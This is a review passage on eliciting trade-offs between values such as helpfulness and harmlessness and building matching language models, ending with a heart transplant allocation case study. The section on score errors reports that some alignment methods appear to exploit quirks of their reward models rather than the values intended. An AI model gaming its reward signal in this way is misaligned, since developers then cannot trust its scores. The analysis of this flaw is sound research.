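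The system's own wording may influence people too. If it tells a decision maker that they give both values equal importance, they may accept this description before thinking about it. Sun and colleagues found that suggesting a score changed people's answers. The ParetoChat tests couldn't detect such an effect because their simulated users had fixed value functions.

### Letting people check the translation

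Ceyhan recommends showing people the parameters, keeping a history of the session and letting them correct mistakes. These features would help an analyst who knows what a weight of 0.8 does, but are less useful to someone who chose ordinary language because they don't understand weights.

A developer could instead show the decision maker what the translation implies. If the language model sets the minimum for harm avoidance at 45, the system could ask the decision maker whether they would really turn down P2, which is 20 points more helpful than P3. They can answer without knowing about scalarizations. With LILO, the developer could show the decision maker a few of the comparisons that the language model made for them. Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest combining free text with more structured feedback in future work.

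Asking before making assumptions also helps, but it takes longer. Ge and colleagues developed a method that keeps a list of unresolved gaps and turns them into multiple-choice questions. It reduced unconfirmed assumptions from 0.69 to 0.37 per run, but raised the number of questions from 2.4 to about 10. Users could also write their own answer if none of the choices fitted. In tests of a simpler multiple-choice method, users did this in 12 per cent of the answers the researchers checked, so a menu without that option would have forced some people to misstate what they wanted.

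Developers can also limit what the language model can change. Drossman and colleagues replaced free-form code with four operations, such as fixing a school's start time or changing the weight on an objective. The share of conversations that reached a best schedule rose from 55 to 65 per cent, and the language model could no longer leave a school without a start time. It could still choose the wrong weight, because any weight is a valid input. To catch such errors, the developer could have the language model translate the same remark several times and ask the decision maker to choose whenever the translations lead to different policies.

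## Turning the answers into the behaviour of a trained model

A solver that plans deliveries can look for a new plan as soon as a user asks for one. A developer who learns that the decision maker wants something between P2 and P4 may have nothing to offer, because each option is a trained model and training takes hours or weeks. The developer therefore needs a way to offer many compromises, and the method they choose limits what kind of answer the decision maker can usefully give.

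### Training a new model for each answer

*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the usual approach. The developer trains a separate reward model for each value, multiplies each reward by a weight, and trains the language model on the total. When the decision maker changes the weights, the developer has to train the language model again.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) report that training one language model for each of 11 sets of weights on helpfulness and harmlessness took 101.94 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialized processor), or about 9.3 per model. Each model had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At one new model per request, a session with six to nine requests, as in the ParetoChat tests, would use 56 to 83 GPU hours.

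Because training starts again anyway, the developer could replace the weighted sum with another formula, such as an achievement function. They would then have to decide whether the compromise should hold in every answer or only on average. Suppose an assistant gives one answer that scores (90, 20) and another that scores (20, 90). The average is (55, 55), but each answer's lower score is 20. A weighted sum avoids this choice, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages.

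However, training on a weighted sum leads only to supported options, which exclude P2, P3 and P4. Training can produce many more policies than these five, and if the front bulges outward between the extremes, training on a weighted sum can produce the compromises there too. The developer usually can't tell in advance whether the front has this shape.

### Merging models that each serve one value

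A cheaper approach is to train one model per value and average their parameters. If $\theta_0$ contains the parameters of the original model and $\theta_i$ those of the model trained for value $i$, the merged model has parameters

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

where the coefficients $\lambda_i$ are the decision maker's weights. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a method of this kind called Rewarded Soups took 18.53 GPU hours to train two models. After that, a new set of weights requires only some arithmetic on the parameters.

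Merging works only if a model halfway between two good models is also good. Training for different values can change the parameters in conflicting ways, and the merged model may then do badly on both. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, trace this conflict to the comparisons that developers train on. For each pair of answers, they use reward models to calculate how much better the preferred answer is on each value, in comparable units. If $g_i$ is the difference on value $i$ and there are $n$ values, the consistency of the pair is

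$$\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

If the preferred answer is one unit better on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the consistency is 1. If it is two units more helpful but one unit less harmless, the consistency is 0.32. Xu and colleagues discard pairs whose consistency is below a threshold, train one model per value on the rest, and merge the models.

On a public dataset from Anthropic, merging without the filter gave reward scores of 1.624 for helpfulness and −0.01 for harmlessness. With a filter threshold of 0.7, the scores rose to 2.199 and 0.568. Stricter thresholds improved the front but shortened it, so fewer extreme compromises remained.

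At a threshold of 0.7, the preferred answer is better on both values in almost every pair the filter keeps. The filter therefore removes the comparisons in which the values conflict, which are the ones a decision analyst would most want to ask about. VC-Soup can do without them because it sets the trade-off later, through the coefficients, which someone still has to choose.

Earlier, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, had tried to prevent interference by making the parameter changes for different values statistically independent. They also let each coefficient range from 0 to 1 without requiring the coefficients to add up to 1, which produces a wider variety of models. Both methods end by scoring many merged models on a small set of prompts and keeping the Pareto optimal ones. A decision maker could choose among these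 a posteriori, but neither study included one.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

Developers can also train a single model that takes the weights as input and adjusts its behaviour to them. *One Model for All* (2026) calls this *controllability*, as opposed to alignment with one fixed preference. *PCHC* (2026) applies the idea beyond language models, to a humanoid robot, with adjustable weights on several objectives and a separate reward for the essential task.

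In Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, the prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the computer draws weights at random and rewards each answer with the weighted sum of its scores on the objectives. When most draws were close to equal weights, the model learned a good range of compromises between harmlessness and helpfulness, but a very narrow range between humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore shifts the draws during training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

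Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as long as Rewarded Soups, and the resulting front was at least as good as the one from 11 separate models. In one example, a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed species and recommended the hobby. With equal weights, it added advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. A decision maker could see all three answers within seconds, because changing the weights requires only a new prompt.

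The prompt accepts only weights, though, and "80%" is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the units of the reward models. Rewards-in-Context, which Lee and colleagues tested for comparison, instead uses prompts that specify a target reward for each value, much like a reference point. The developer has to know the range of each reward beforehand.

Developers can also try prompts on models that have had no special training. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, asking each to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a particular value. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed little, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value. Grok 4 and Gemma 3 changed a lot in both directions.

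Requests about several values interfered with each other. When two values were opposed, the models tended to follow one and neglect the other. When a prompt covered five values, the one with the strongest positive request dominated, and the models mostly moved only towards neutral on the values they were asked to reject. A list of five requested strengths therefore gives a decision maker much less control than a reference point with five targets.

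### Comparisons made under stated weights

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) train a weight-conditioned policy from comparisons. Each question presents two short stretches of behaviour and a list of weights. The probability of each choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the weighted sum of a stretch's rewards in place of a single reward. The computer learns the rewards from the answers and trains one policy to do well under any weights. In a simulated highway task, the objectives are to drive fast, keep to the right-hand lane and avoid collisions. An operator could put more weight on safety in bad weather without retraining the policy.

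People could answer such questions, but each question already sets the weights. A person would have to say which drive they would prefer if safety counted for 70 per cent and speed for 30 per cent, which few people could do reliably. Their answers would show what they regard as safe or fast, but not how much safety matters to them. In value alignment terms, the method learns groundings and leaves value systems to be chosen later.

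The questions are much easier when all the weight is on one objective, because the person only has to say, for example, which drive is safer. Mu and colleagues prove that comparisons on one objective at a time are enough to identify the whole Pareto front from a list of policies, including unsupported options. But the policy they train maximizes a weighted sum, so no choice of weights can steer it to those options.

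A program that knew the true rewards answered all the questions in the experiments. In each round of feedback, it compared 300 pairs under 10 sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers. On most tasks, the resulting policy did about as well as one trained on the true rewards, and on the highway task it did better. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such simulated teachers as common, but argues that tests with real people are essential because the results can differ.

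### Setting minimum levels while the model writes

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a developer can also adjust its choices as it writes. Multi-objective decoding, or MOD, runs one trained model per value and blends their predictions for each token according to a set of weights. Changing these weights requires no further training, but every model has to run for every token.

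*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which is based on Simon's idea of satisficing and accepts minimum levels instead of weights. The developer picks one objective to maximize and sets a threshold for each of the others, much like a reservation level.

Let $\pi_0(z)$ be the original model's probability of writing token $z$ next, and let $Q_i(z)$ be the reward that the finished answer would be expected to earn on objective $i$ after that token. SITAlign looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that solve

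$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[Q_1(z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[Q_i(z)\big] \ge b_i \;\text{ for } i \ge 2$$

where $b_i$ is the threshold for objective $i$. The term with $\beta$ is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The solution has the form

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\Big[Q_1(z) + \sum_{i\ge2}\lambda_i Q_i(z)\Big]\Big)$$

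The numbers $\lambda_i$, called *multipliers*, are weights that the computer chooses to meet the thresholds. If the answer exceeds the threshold for an objective, that objective's multiplier is zero and the objective has no influence. Otherwise, the multiplier is just large enough to bring the expected reward up to the threshold.

A multiplier also measures the rate at which the maximized quantity would increase if the threshold were lowered slightly. SITAlign estimates this rate at every token but, unlike the surrogate worth trade-off method, doesn't show it to anyone.

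Calculating the multipliers exactly would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximate formula. To estimate $Q_i$, it samples ways of finishing the answer and scores them. It does this for 10 possible tokens at each step, so a 100-token answer with two objectives needs 2,000 estimates. Changing a threshold requires no retraining, but generating each answer takes much more computation.

The thresholds apply to an average over possible tokens. Suppose the next token had five candidates with the same expected scores as P1 to P5, and the threshold for harm avoidance were 38. Without the penalty term, the best solution would choose the first candidate 74 per cent of the time and the fifth 26 per cent of the time, for an average of (72, 38). SITAlign repeats the calculation at the next token, so it may recover from a bad start. But a decision maker who sets a minimum of 38 probably doesn't expect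 the assistant to aim for 20 most of the time and 90 the rest.

In the main experiment, SITAlign maximized helpfulness with a threshold for harmlessness, using prompts from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of a baseline model, and the *win-tie rate* is the share it judged at least as good as the baseline's. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent higher than MOD's. In a similar test with a threshold for humour, the gain was about 10 per cent.

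However, MOD had the higher win-tie rate for harmlessness, so neither method Pareto-dominates the other. With less weight on harmlessness, MOD might have been just as helpful as SITAlign. The experiment supports the modest claim that an assistant can be more helpful if it stops pursuing further harmlessness once it reaches a certain level.

The researchers set that level without asking a person what it should be. They generated answers, scored them for harmlessness with a reward model whose scores ranged from −36 to 0, and had GPT-4 judge whether each was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers that scored −12 or more to be harmless, and the researchers used −12 as the threshold. This threshold also gave a 50 per cent win-tie rate for harmlessness, the rate they had chosen for all their comparisons. The threshold for humour, −0.5, met the same criterion.

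The researchers suggest that human feedback could refine the thresholds, and recognize that acceptable levels vary between users and situations. A decision maker might well reject a threshold at which almost one answer in ten could be harmful. The researchers already had much of the information that person would need: when they raised the threshold, helpfulness fell steadily, while harmlessness improved at first and then levelled off.

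### Evolving a population of models

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies NSGA-II to language models. Each member of the population is an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that changes the behaviour of a fixed model. A reward model scores each adapter's helpfulness, a safety classifier scores its harmlessness, and a set of factual questions tests its honesty.

The population has only 32 members, so EvoPref also keeps an archive. It divides each of the three scores into ten bands and stores at most one adapter for each combination of bands. After 50 generations and 48 GPU hours, the archive contained 187 adapters on average. About a third of them favoured helpfulness, slightly fewer favoured safety, and the rest were balanced.

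Such an archive is like a longer version of the table of five policies. A decision maker could search it by setting target levels, comparing options or asking to improve one value, and could try another option just by switching adapters. The archive can also include unsupported options.

Guo and colleagues compared EvoPref with four *gradient methods*, which adjust a single model step by step to fit people's recorded comparisons. They sorted prompts into 50 groups and measured the share of groups in which each method predicted people's preferences with more than 60 per cent accuracy. The share was 82.5 per cent for EvoPref and 70.0 per cent for ORPO, the best gradient method. EvoPref also gave formulaic answers to fewer prompts, 11.0 per cent against 20.6 per cent. The two scored almost the same on a general test of quality, at 75.5 and 75.0 per cent.

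Maintaining variety seems to matter more than evolution. When Guo and colleagues removed the crowding distance from NSGA-II, coverage fell to 70.0 per cent, the same as ORPO's. The comparison also favours EvoPref, because it produced more than 100 models while each gradient method produced one. Merged or weight-conditioned models would have made a fairer comparison. At the speed Lee and colleagues measured, 48 GPU hours would be enough to train about five models of this size, each with different weights.

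People couldn't score every answer during such a search, because testing 32 adapters on 256 prompts in each of 50 generations produces about 410,000 answers. But they could compare a few adapters every ten generations, as in the methods that combine NSGA-II with a preference model. Guo and colleagues leave human feedback during the search to future work.

### What it costs to change one's mind

The table compares the approaches. The training times come from different experiments on models with seven billion parameters, so they are only a rough guide. They exclude the time needed to build reward models.

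| Approach | Answers it accepts | Training beforehand (GPU hours) | Cost of a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | Weights, or another formula | None | About 9.3 GPU hours |
| Merging | Weights | About 18.5 for two values | Averaging parameters |
| Weights or targets in the prompt | Weights, or targets with Rewards-in-Context | 9 to 20 | A new prompt |
| Adjustment while writing | Weights with MOD, thresholds with SITAlign | Depends on the existing models | No training, but every answer takes more computation |
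| Evolved archive | Anything that can rank a list | 48 | Switching adapters |

None of the first four approaches can use a comparison between two compromises directly, so the developer would first have to infer weights or thresholds from it. Training on several objectives may come to require less computation. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) uses a simple formula in place of a calculation that is too computationally demanding for large models.

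Most of these computational demands are low enough for an interactive session. But none of the experiments with MAESTRO, SITAlign, EvoPref, VC-Soup and its predecessor, VALUEFLOW or Mu and colleagues' method included a person who looked at attainable compromises and revised a request. Lee and colleagues tried 11 evenly spaced sets of weights. Kim and colleagues recruited 25 people, but only to check how well their system scored texts.

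Some researchers would rather avoid the questions altogether. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) aims to serve users "without probing users for preference vector inputs". This makes sense for someone who just wants a recipe, but less sense for a developer choosing one policy for millions of users. Researchers outside language modelling may be further along. *LEMUR* (2026) cites a 2026 machine learning conference paper on human-in-the-loop policy optimization with multiple objectives.

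A developer could build the missing loop from existing parts. They could run a weight-conditioned model at 11 settings, have testers score its answers, and put the results in a table. The decision maker could then use the reference point method to pick a setting, read some of the model's answers at that setting, and change the targets. The next round could start immediately. If no setting came close to the targets, the developer could train another model before the next session.

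### When the search exploits errors in the scores

In most of these systems, reward models do the scoring instead of testers, and a search for high scores tends to find their mistakes.

Lee and colleagues rescored every method's answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply. They conclude that Rewards-in-Context had learned to score well on particular reward models, not to follow the values behind them. Xu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their VC-Soup experiments. A method that adds up the training objectives for different values sometimes earned competitive reward scores but did poorly when GPT-4 compared its answers with VC-Soup's. They suspect that the method exploits quirks of the reward models, although GPT-4's comparisons may also just reflect different criteria.

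Choosing the highest score from a long list can mislead a decision maker even if no adapter was deliberately trained on the scores. Suppose 187 adapters all have a true harm avoidance of 50, and the scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest score will be about 64 on average. A decision maker who asks for the safest adapter will get one that is no safer than the others. Testing for Pareto optimality doesn't fix this, because a lucky error can put an option on the front and push a better one off it.

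Using the same judge for the search and the evaluation hides the problem. EvoPref's safest adapter gave safe answers to 93.8 per cent of a set of adversarial prompts, but the classifier that judged them had also guided the search. GPT-4 helped to set SITAlign's thresholds and then judged its answers.

Language models can also disagree about whether a text supports or opposes a value. When Kim and colleagues asked several models to rate how strongly texts supported a value, they found this disagreement in 48 per cent of cases. Asking the models to rank the texts instead reduced it to 29 per cent. Comparisons therefore seem to give more consistent results than ratings for language models as well as for people.

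Thresholds might limit the damage, because there is no benefit in pushing a score far above the required level. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* raises this possibility but doesn't test it. SITAlign still maximizes one reward without an upper limit, so errors in that reward remain a risk. It would be safer to use reward models only to shortlist candidate models, then have people score fresh answers from each shortlisted model before the decision maker sees the table.

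## Heart transplant allocation, followed from questions to policy

The heart transplant study from the first section goes all the way from asking people questions to training a policy, unlike the experiments with language models. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked people what a national transplant system should achieve. They then trained a policy, a rule for deciding which patient gets each donated heart, to match the answers.

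*Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) describes the current US rule for adult hearts, which dates from October 2018. The rule combines six levels of medical urgency with blood type and distance to make 68 tiers. Each heart goes to the highest tier that has a compatible patient and, within that tier, to whoever has waited longest. Because this order is lexicographic, a small difference that changes a patient's tier outweighs any difference in waiting time. A patient at the most urgent level who is 600 nautical miles away ranks below a third-level patient within 250 miles.

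### Questions about patients and questions about outcomes

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets these rules, has been moving towards *continuous distribution*, which ranks patients by a weighted sum of scores for attributes such as urgency and distance. Lung allocation switched in March 2023. The heart version stalled in 2025, when the federal agency that oversees OPTN told it to pause. According to OPTN (2025), the main reason was concern about organs going to patients out of list order. In July 2025, OPTN recorded that several members of the heart committee feared the pause would endanger patients.

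OPTN uses the *analytic hierarchy process* to help choose the weights. Participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which should matter more in ranking patients if all else is equal. Other researchers ask which of two patients should get a kidney. These are *decision-level* questions, because they concern the choices the system makes. Zilberstein and colleagues prefer *outcome-level* questions, which concern the overall results of those choices, because they see decisions as means and outcomes as ends.

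Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, simulated many sets of weights. Lowering the weight on distance below about 10 per cent made lungs travel farther without saving many more lives, and raising it above 10 per cent led to significantly more deaths. Nobody could work out that figure by comparing blood type with distance, because it depends on who is waiting and where they live. The question also doesn't state how large the differences in blood type and distance are, as a swing weighting question would. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, warn that a poorly designed elicitation method can distort a community's values.

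Outcome-level questions are also incomplete, because averages don't show how the system treats any one patient. Some people may object to passing over a patient who has waited for years, whatever the effect on the totals.

### Six objectives for the whole system

The researchers chose six objectives with the help of clinical experts and earlier work on allocation:

- **Life years gained:** how much longer recipients should live than if they had stayed on the waiting list, averaged over all donated hearts.
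- **Waiting-list survival:** the share of patients without a transplant who survive for a year after joining the list.
- **Transplant rate:** the share of patients who get a heart within a year.
- **Rate for disadvantaged communities:** the share of listed patients from economically distressed areas who get a heart.
- **Rate for biologically disadvantaged patients:** the same share for patients who are hard to match because of blood type O or antibodies against many donors.
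- **Distance:** the average number of miles a heart travels, where lower is better.

These objectives can conflict. Giving hearts to the sickest patients prevents deaths on the waiting list, but some of those patients live only a short time after the operation.

Each question shows two profiles, each a list of six outcomes. In one example, Option B has 0.7 more life years per heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than Option A, but 95 fewer transplants. The participant chooses A, B or "too close to call".

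### Cutting down the possible weights

Zilberstein and colleagues assume that each person's value function is a weighted sum. Their algorithm begins with *cutting planes*, which are easiest to see with two weights.

Suppose a developer uses the method for helpfulness and harm avoidance, again with weights of $w$ and $1-w$. At first, $w$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The computer makes up two profiles that would tie if $w$ were 0.5, such as (60, 40) and (40, 60). If the decision maker prefers the first,

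$$60w + 40(1-w) > 40w + 60(1-w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > 0.5$$

and half of the range is gone. The next question could compare (55, 35) with (45, 65), which tie at 0.75. If the decision maker prefers (45, 65), $w$ must be below 0.75. Ten answers that each halve the range would leave less than a thousandth of it.

Six weights that add up to 1 form a five-dimensional region of possibilities, and each answer removes part of it. The computer aims each cut through the *analytic center*, the point where the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest. It chooses the cut's direction based on where the weights seem most uncertain. An answer of "too close to call" keeps only the weights near the cut. Each cut also leaves a small margin so that a slightly wrong answer doesn't exclude the true weights.

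Cutting planes work well in practice, but they can stall, and nobody can say in advance how many questions they will need.

### Sieving the remaining profiles

If 30 questions aren't enough, the algorithm switches to *sieving*, a technique Zilberstein and colleagues adapted from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025). That paper studies how to find the best of a huge number of options by comparing two at a time.

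The computer creates millions of profiles whose squared scores add up to 1. The favourite of a person with a weighted-sum value function is the profile whose scores are in the same proportions as their weights, so finding it reveals the weights. For weights of 0.6 and 0.4, that profile is (0.83, 0.55).

The computer first discards every profile that can't beat the current favourite under any weights still possible after the cuts. It then repeats three steps:

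1. Draw a small random sample of the remaining profiles.
2. Ask the person to compare them, two at a time, until the sample is in order.
3. Work out which other profiles can't beat the best one in the sample, and discard them without asking.

The third step makes most of the questions unnecessary. For example, someone with a weighted-sum value function who prefers (60, 40) to (40, 60) must also prefer (70, 30) to (50, 50), because the difference is (20, −20) in both cases. In the original algorithm, each round removes at least half of the options on average.

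If all the answers are correct and the person's value function is a weighted sum, the final weights will be within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, with both scaled to length 1. The study used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05.

### How many questions it takes

No algorithm can achieve this accuracy with a few questions. Each question has three possible answers, so $Q$ questions can produce at most $3^Q$ different sets of answers. With $d$ objectives, the algorithm has to distinguish roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ sets of weights. The number of questions must therefore grow at least in proportion to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Ignoring constants, six objectives and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 give 3.2 million sets of weights, which would take about 14 questions to tell apart. Halving the error would add about three more. The guarantee for sieving is looser, since its limit on the number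 of questions grows roughly with the square of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Without the assumption of a weighted sum, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Suppose the computer is searching for an outcome that suits two people, given only that higher scores are never worse. Each person accepts certain combinations of half the objectives, in no particular pattern. There are 20 ways to choose half of six objectives and 184,756 ways to choose half of 20. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations.

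This is their main argument for using a weighted sum, but it only shows that some assumption is necessary. NEMO's additive functions require a weaker assumption and could represent the preferences of someone who cares less about each extra life year as the total rises.

In simulations with six objectives, random questions failed to reach the target accuracy within 250 questions. Sieving alone needed over 100 questions for the stricter accuracy targets, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The combined algorithm needed fewer than either. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) describes a near-optimal method that runs a binary search on one weight at a time. The combined algorithm was about as fast as this method, and its estimates were 30 per cent more accurate when the simulated answers contained errors.

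Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik also prove that an unlucky choice of questions can make it impossible to learn the weights. If one option in every pair is better on all the objectives, everyone gives the same answers, whatever their weights.

### The participants and their weights

The researchers shared their survey with members of academic communities, and 26 people completed it, answering between 17 and 74 questions (39.8 on average). Another 22 people left after an average of 8.3 questions. The researchers excluded them, so the results omit nearly half of the people who started. Those who left may have found the questions too hard, too long or too unpleasant, and their weights could well differ from those of the people who finished.

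The table gives the average weights. Each weight covers the whole scale for that objective.

| Objective | Scale | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Waiting-list survival | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
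| Distance | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Dividing each weight by the length of its scale gives trade-off rates. One more life year per heart is worth as much as 3.9 percentage points of waiting-list survival, or about 540 fewer miles. These rates are easier to question than the weights. For example, a transplant surgeon might think 540 miles is far too many.

Participants disagreed considerably about the weights. For biologically disadvantaged patients, the standard deviation of the weights is larger than the mean, so a few people probably gave this objective a lot of weight and most gave it very little. The researchers averaged the weights, which maximizes the participants' total value if a point on one person's scale counts the same as a point on another's. They mention other ways to combine preferences but didn't test them.

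The sample can't represent the people the policy affects. More than half of the participants had doctorates, and 15 of the 26 lived in the northeastern United States. The researchers don't report how many were patients or transplant doctors. They note that 26 is comparable to the number of large US transplant centers, but that doesn't make the participants similar to the people who work at those centers.

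### How well the weights predicted new answers

Each participant then compared 10 random pairs of profiles. Their estimated weights correctly predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80.0 per cent excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers.

The researchers also report 91.2 per cent accuracy when a prediction counts as correct even if the weights favour the wrong profile by up to 0.1. That tolerance is generous, because the new policy improves on the current one by only 0.133 on the same scale.

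Some of the wrong predictions may come from unstable answers rather than a bad model. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that people didn't always give the same answer when asked to compare the same kidney patients in several sessions. The heart study used new pairs for its test, so it can't show whether wrong predictions came from inconsistent answers or from preferences that a weighted sum can't represent.

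A weighted sum may not capture how people make these decisions. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation and questioned whether simple models capture how people make moral decisions. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore tested whether language models, which can follow more complicated reasoning, would predict the answers better.

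Thirteen participants had explained at least one of their choices in writing. The researchers gave three language models each person's earlier answers and explanations, and the models correctly predicted between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent of the new answers. When the prompt also included the person's estimated weights, accuracy rose to between 72.3 and 79.2 per cent. The weighted sum alone was 82.3 per cent accurate. Combining the two methods, with the language model used only when the weighted sum gave the two profiles similar scores, was at most 77.7 per cent accurate.

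These results support using the weighted sum for prediction, but the test was small. Thirteen people answered 130 questions in total, so the difference between 82.3 and 79.2 per cent is four answers. The language models' failure doesn't show that the participants' preferences were linear. Fitting an additive function with curves to the same answers would test for linearity more directly.

### The policy that the answers produced

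To turn the average weights into a policy, the researchers used patient and donor records from January to March 2019. An optimizer with access to the records for the whole period found the best allocation under those weights. A neural network then learned to imitate its choices using only what was known when each heart arrived. The researchers tested the resulting policy on records from April to December 2019, using statistical models to estimate how long each patient would have lived with and without a transplant.

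The table compares the new policy with the current one and with a *greedy* policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years from it. The last column is the *hindsight optimum*, the best result possible for someone who knew the future.

| | Current | Greedy | New | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
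| Transplant rate | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Rate for disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Distance (miles) | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Value under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The new policy improves five objectives but increases distance by 121 miles, so it doesn't Pareto-dominate the current policy. Distance has a weight of only 0.04, so the extra miles lower the new policy's value by less than 0.005. They could matter more to a surgeon, because a donated heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, and longer journeys increase the risk of losing the heart or of the transplant failing.

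The shares in the last row depend on where each scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. If the survival scale started at 80 per cent instead of 50, and each percentage point kept its value, the current policy's share would fall from 0.66 to 0.47 and the new policy's from 0.95 to 0.92. Wherever the zeros are set, the new policy closes 84 per cent of the gap between the current policy and the hindsight optimum, and the greedy policy closes 77 per cent.

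About nine tenths of the new policy's improvement over the current one comes from life years gained, which the greedy policy also increases without using participants' answers. Those answers mainly affect who benefits. Compared with the greedy policy, the new one gains 0.11 fewer life years per heart but raises the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities by 5.4 percentage points. It also raises the rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, which the greedy policy would lower from its current level.

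### Made-up profiles or attainable ones

The questions can include profiles that are not attainable. In the example question, the two options had waiting-list survival of 53.5 and 67.4 per cent, but every simulated policy gave about 87 per cent. Participants gave this objective their second-highest weight, yet even the hindsight optimum raised it by only 0.3 percentage points.

This could mislead the researchers unless people's trade-off rates are constant, as a weighted sum assumes. For example, someone might give up many life years to raise survival from a low 53 per cent, but far fewer to raise it from 87 per cent.

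Zilberstein and colleagues chose made-up profiles because the attainable outcomes can change with the patients, the supply of donors, medical practice and the kinds of policy that developers can build. They wanted weights that would still be useful after such changes. If an elicitation method only guarantees a good choice among current policies, that guarantee may not hold for future ones.

Other researchers have asked only about attainable outcomes. Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2020), in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*, simulate the results of a list of kidney allocation policies and use comparisons between those results to recommend one. Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, used a similar approach for policies that decide which COVID-19 patients to treat first, recommending the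 policy with the best worst-case value under the weights that remain possible.

The lung policy was developed with a method closer to the reference point method. Papalexopoulos and colleagues built a dashboard that let users set targets for outcomes such as deaths, distance and children's transplant rates. Within seconds, the computer returned weights that met the targets or, if that was impossible, weights that missed them by the smallest total amount. In one example, the user asked for as few deaths as possible, a median distance of at most 200 nautical miles, and no fall in the transplant rate for young children. The resulting weights reduced predicted deaths from 1,077 to 932 and met both limits. After seeing how deaths changed with distance, the lung committee chose a weight of 10 per cent on distance, which became part of national policy.

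OPTN's kidney committee has a similar tool. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (2025) describes an interactive website based on thousands of simulated policies. The researchers made this possible by cutting the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds.

These dashboards show people what they would have to give up for a request before they commit to it. But they show only what is attainable in the simulator, and the lung simulator used records from 2009 to 2011 for a policy that began in 2023. That gap supports Zilberstein and colleagues' argument for weights that can still be used when the set of options changes.

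Researchers could also combine the two approaches by first estimating the weights from made-up profiles, then asking people to compare the best few simulated policies. Sieving works on any finite list of profiles, including simulated policies, though it then guarantees only a good choice from that list. Zilberstein and colleagues don't report asking participants whether they would accept hearts travelling 121 miles farther in return for 5.6 more life years each.

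## When the people asked disagree

Most interactive methods are designed to elicit preferences from one decision maker. *Group Decision Making in Multiobjective Optimization* (Pajasmaa, Miettinen and Silvennoinen, 2024) reviewed methods for groups and found that the field has concentrated on supporting a single person. But an AI assistant may have millions of users, and its answers also affect people who never use it.

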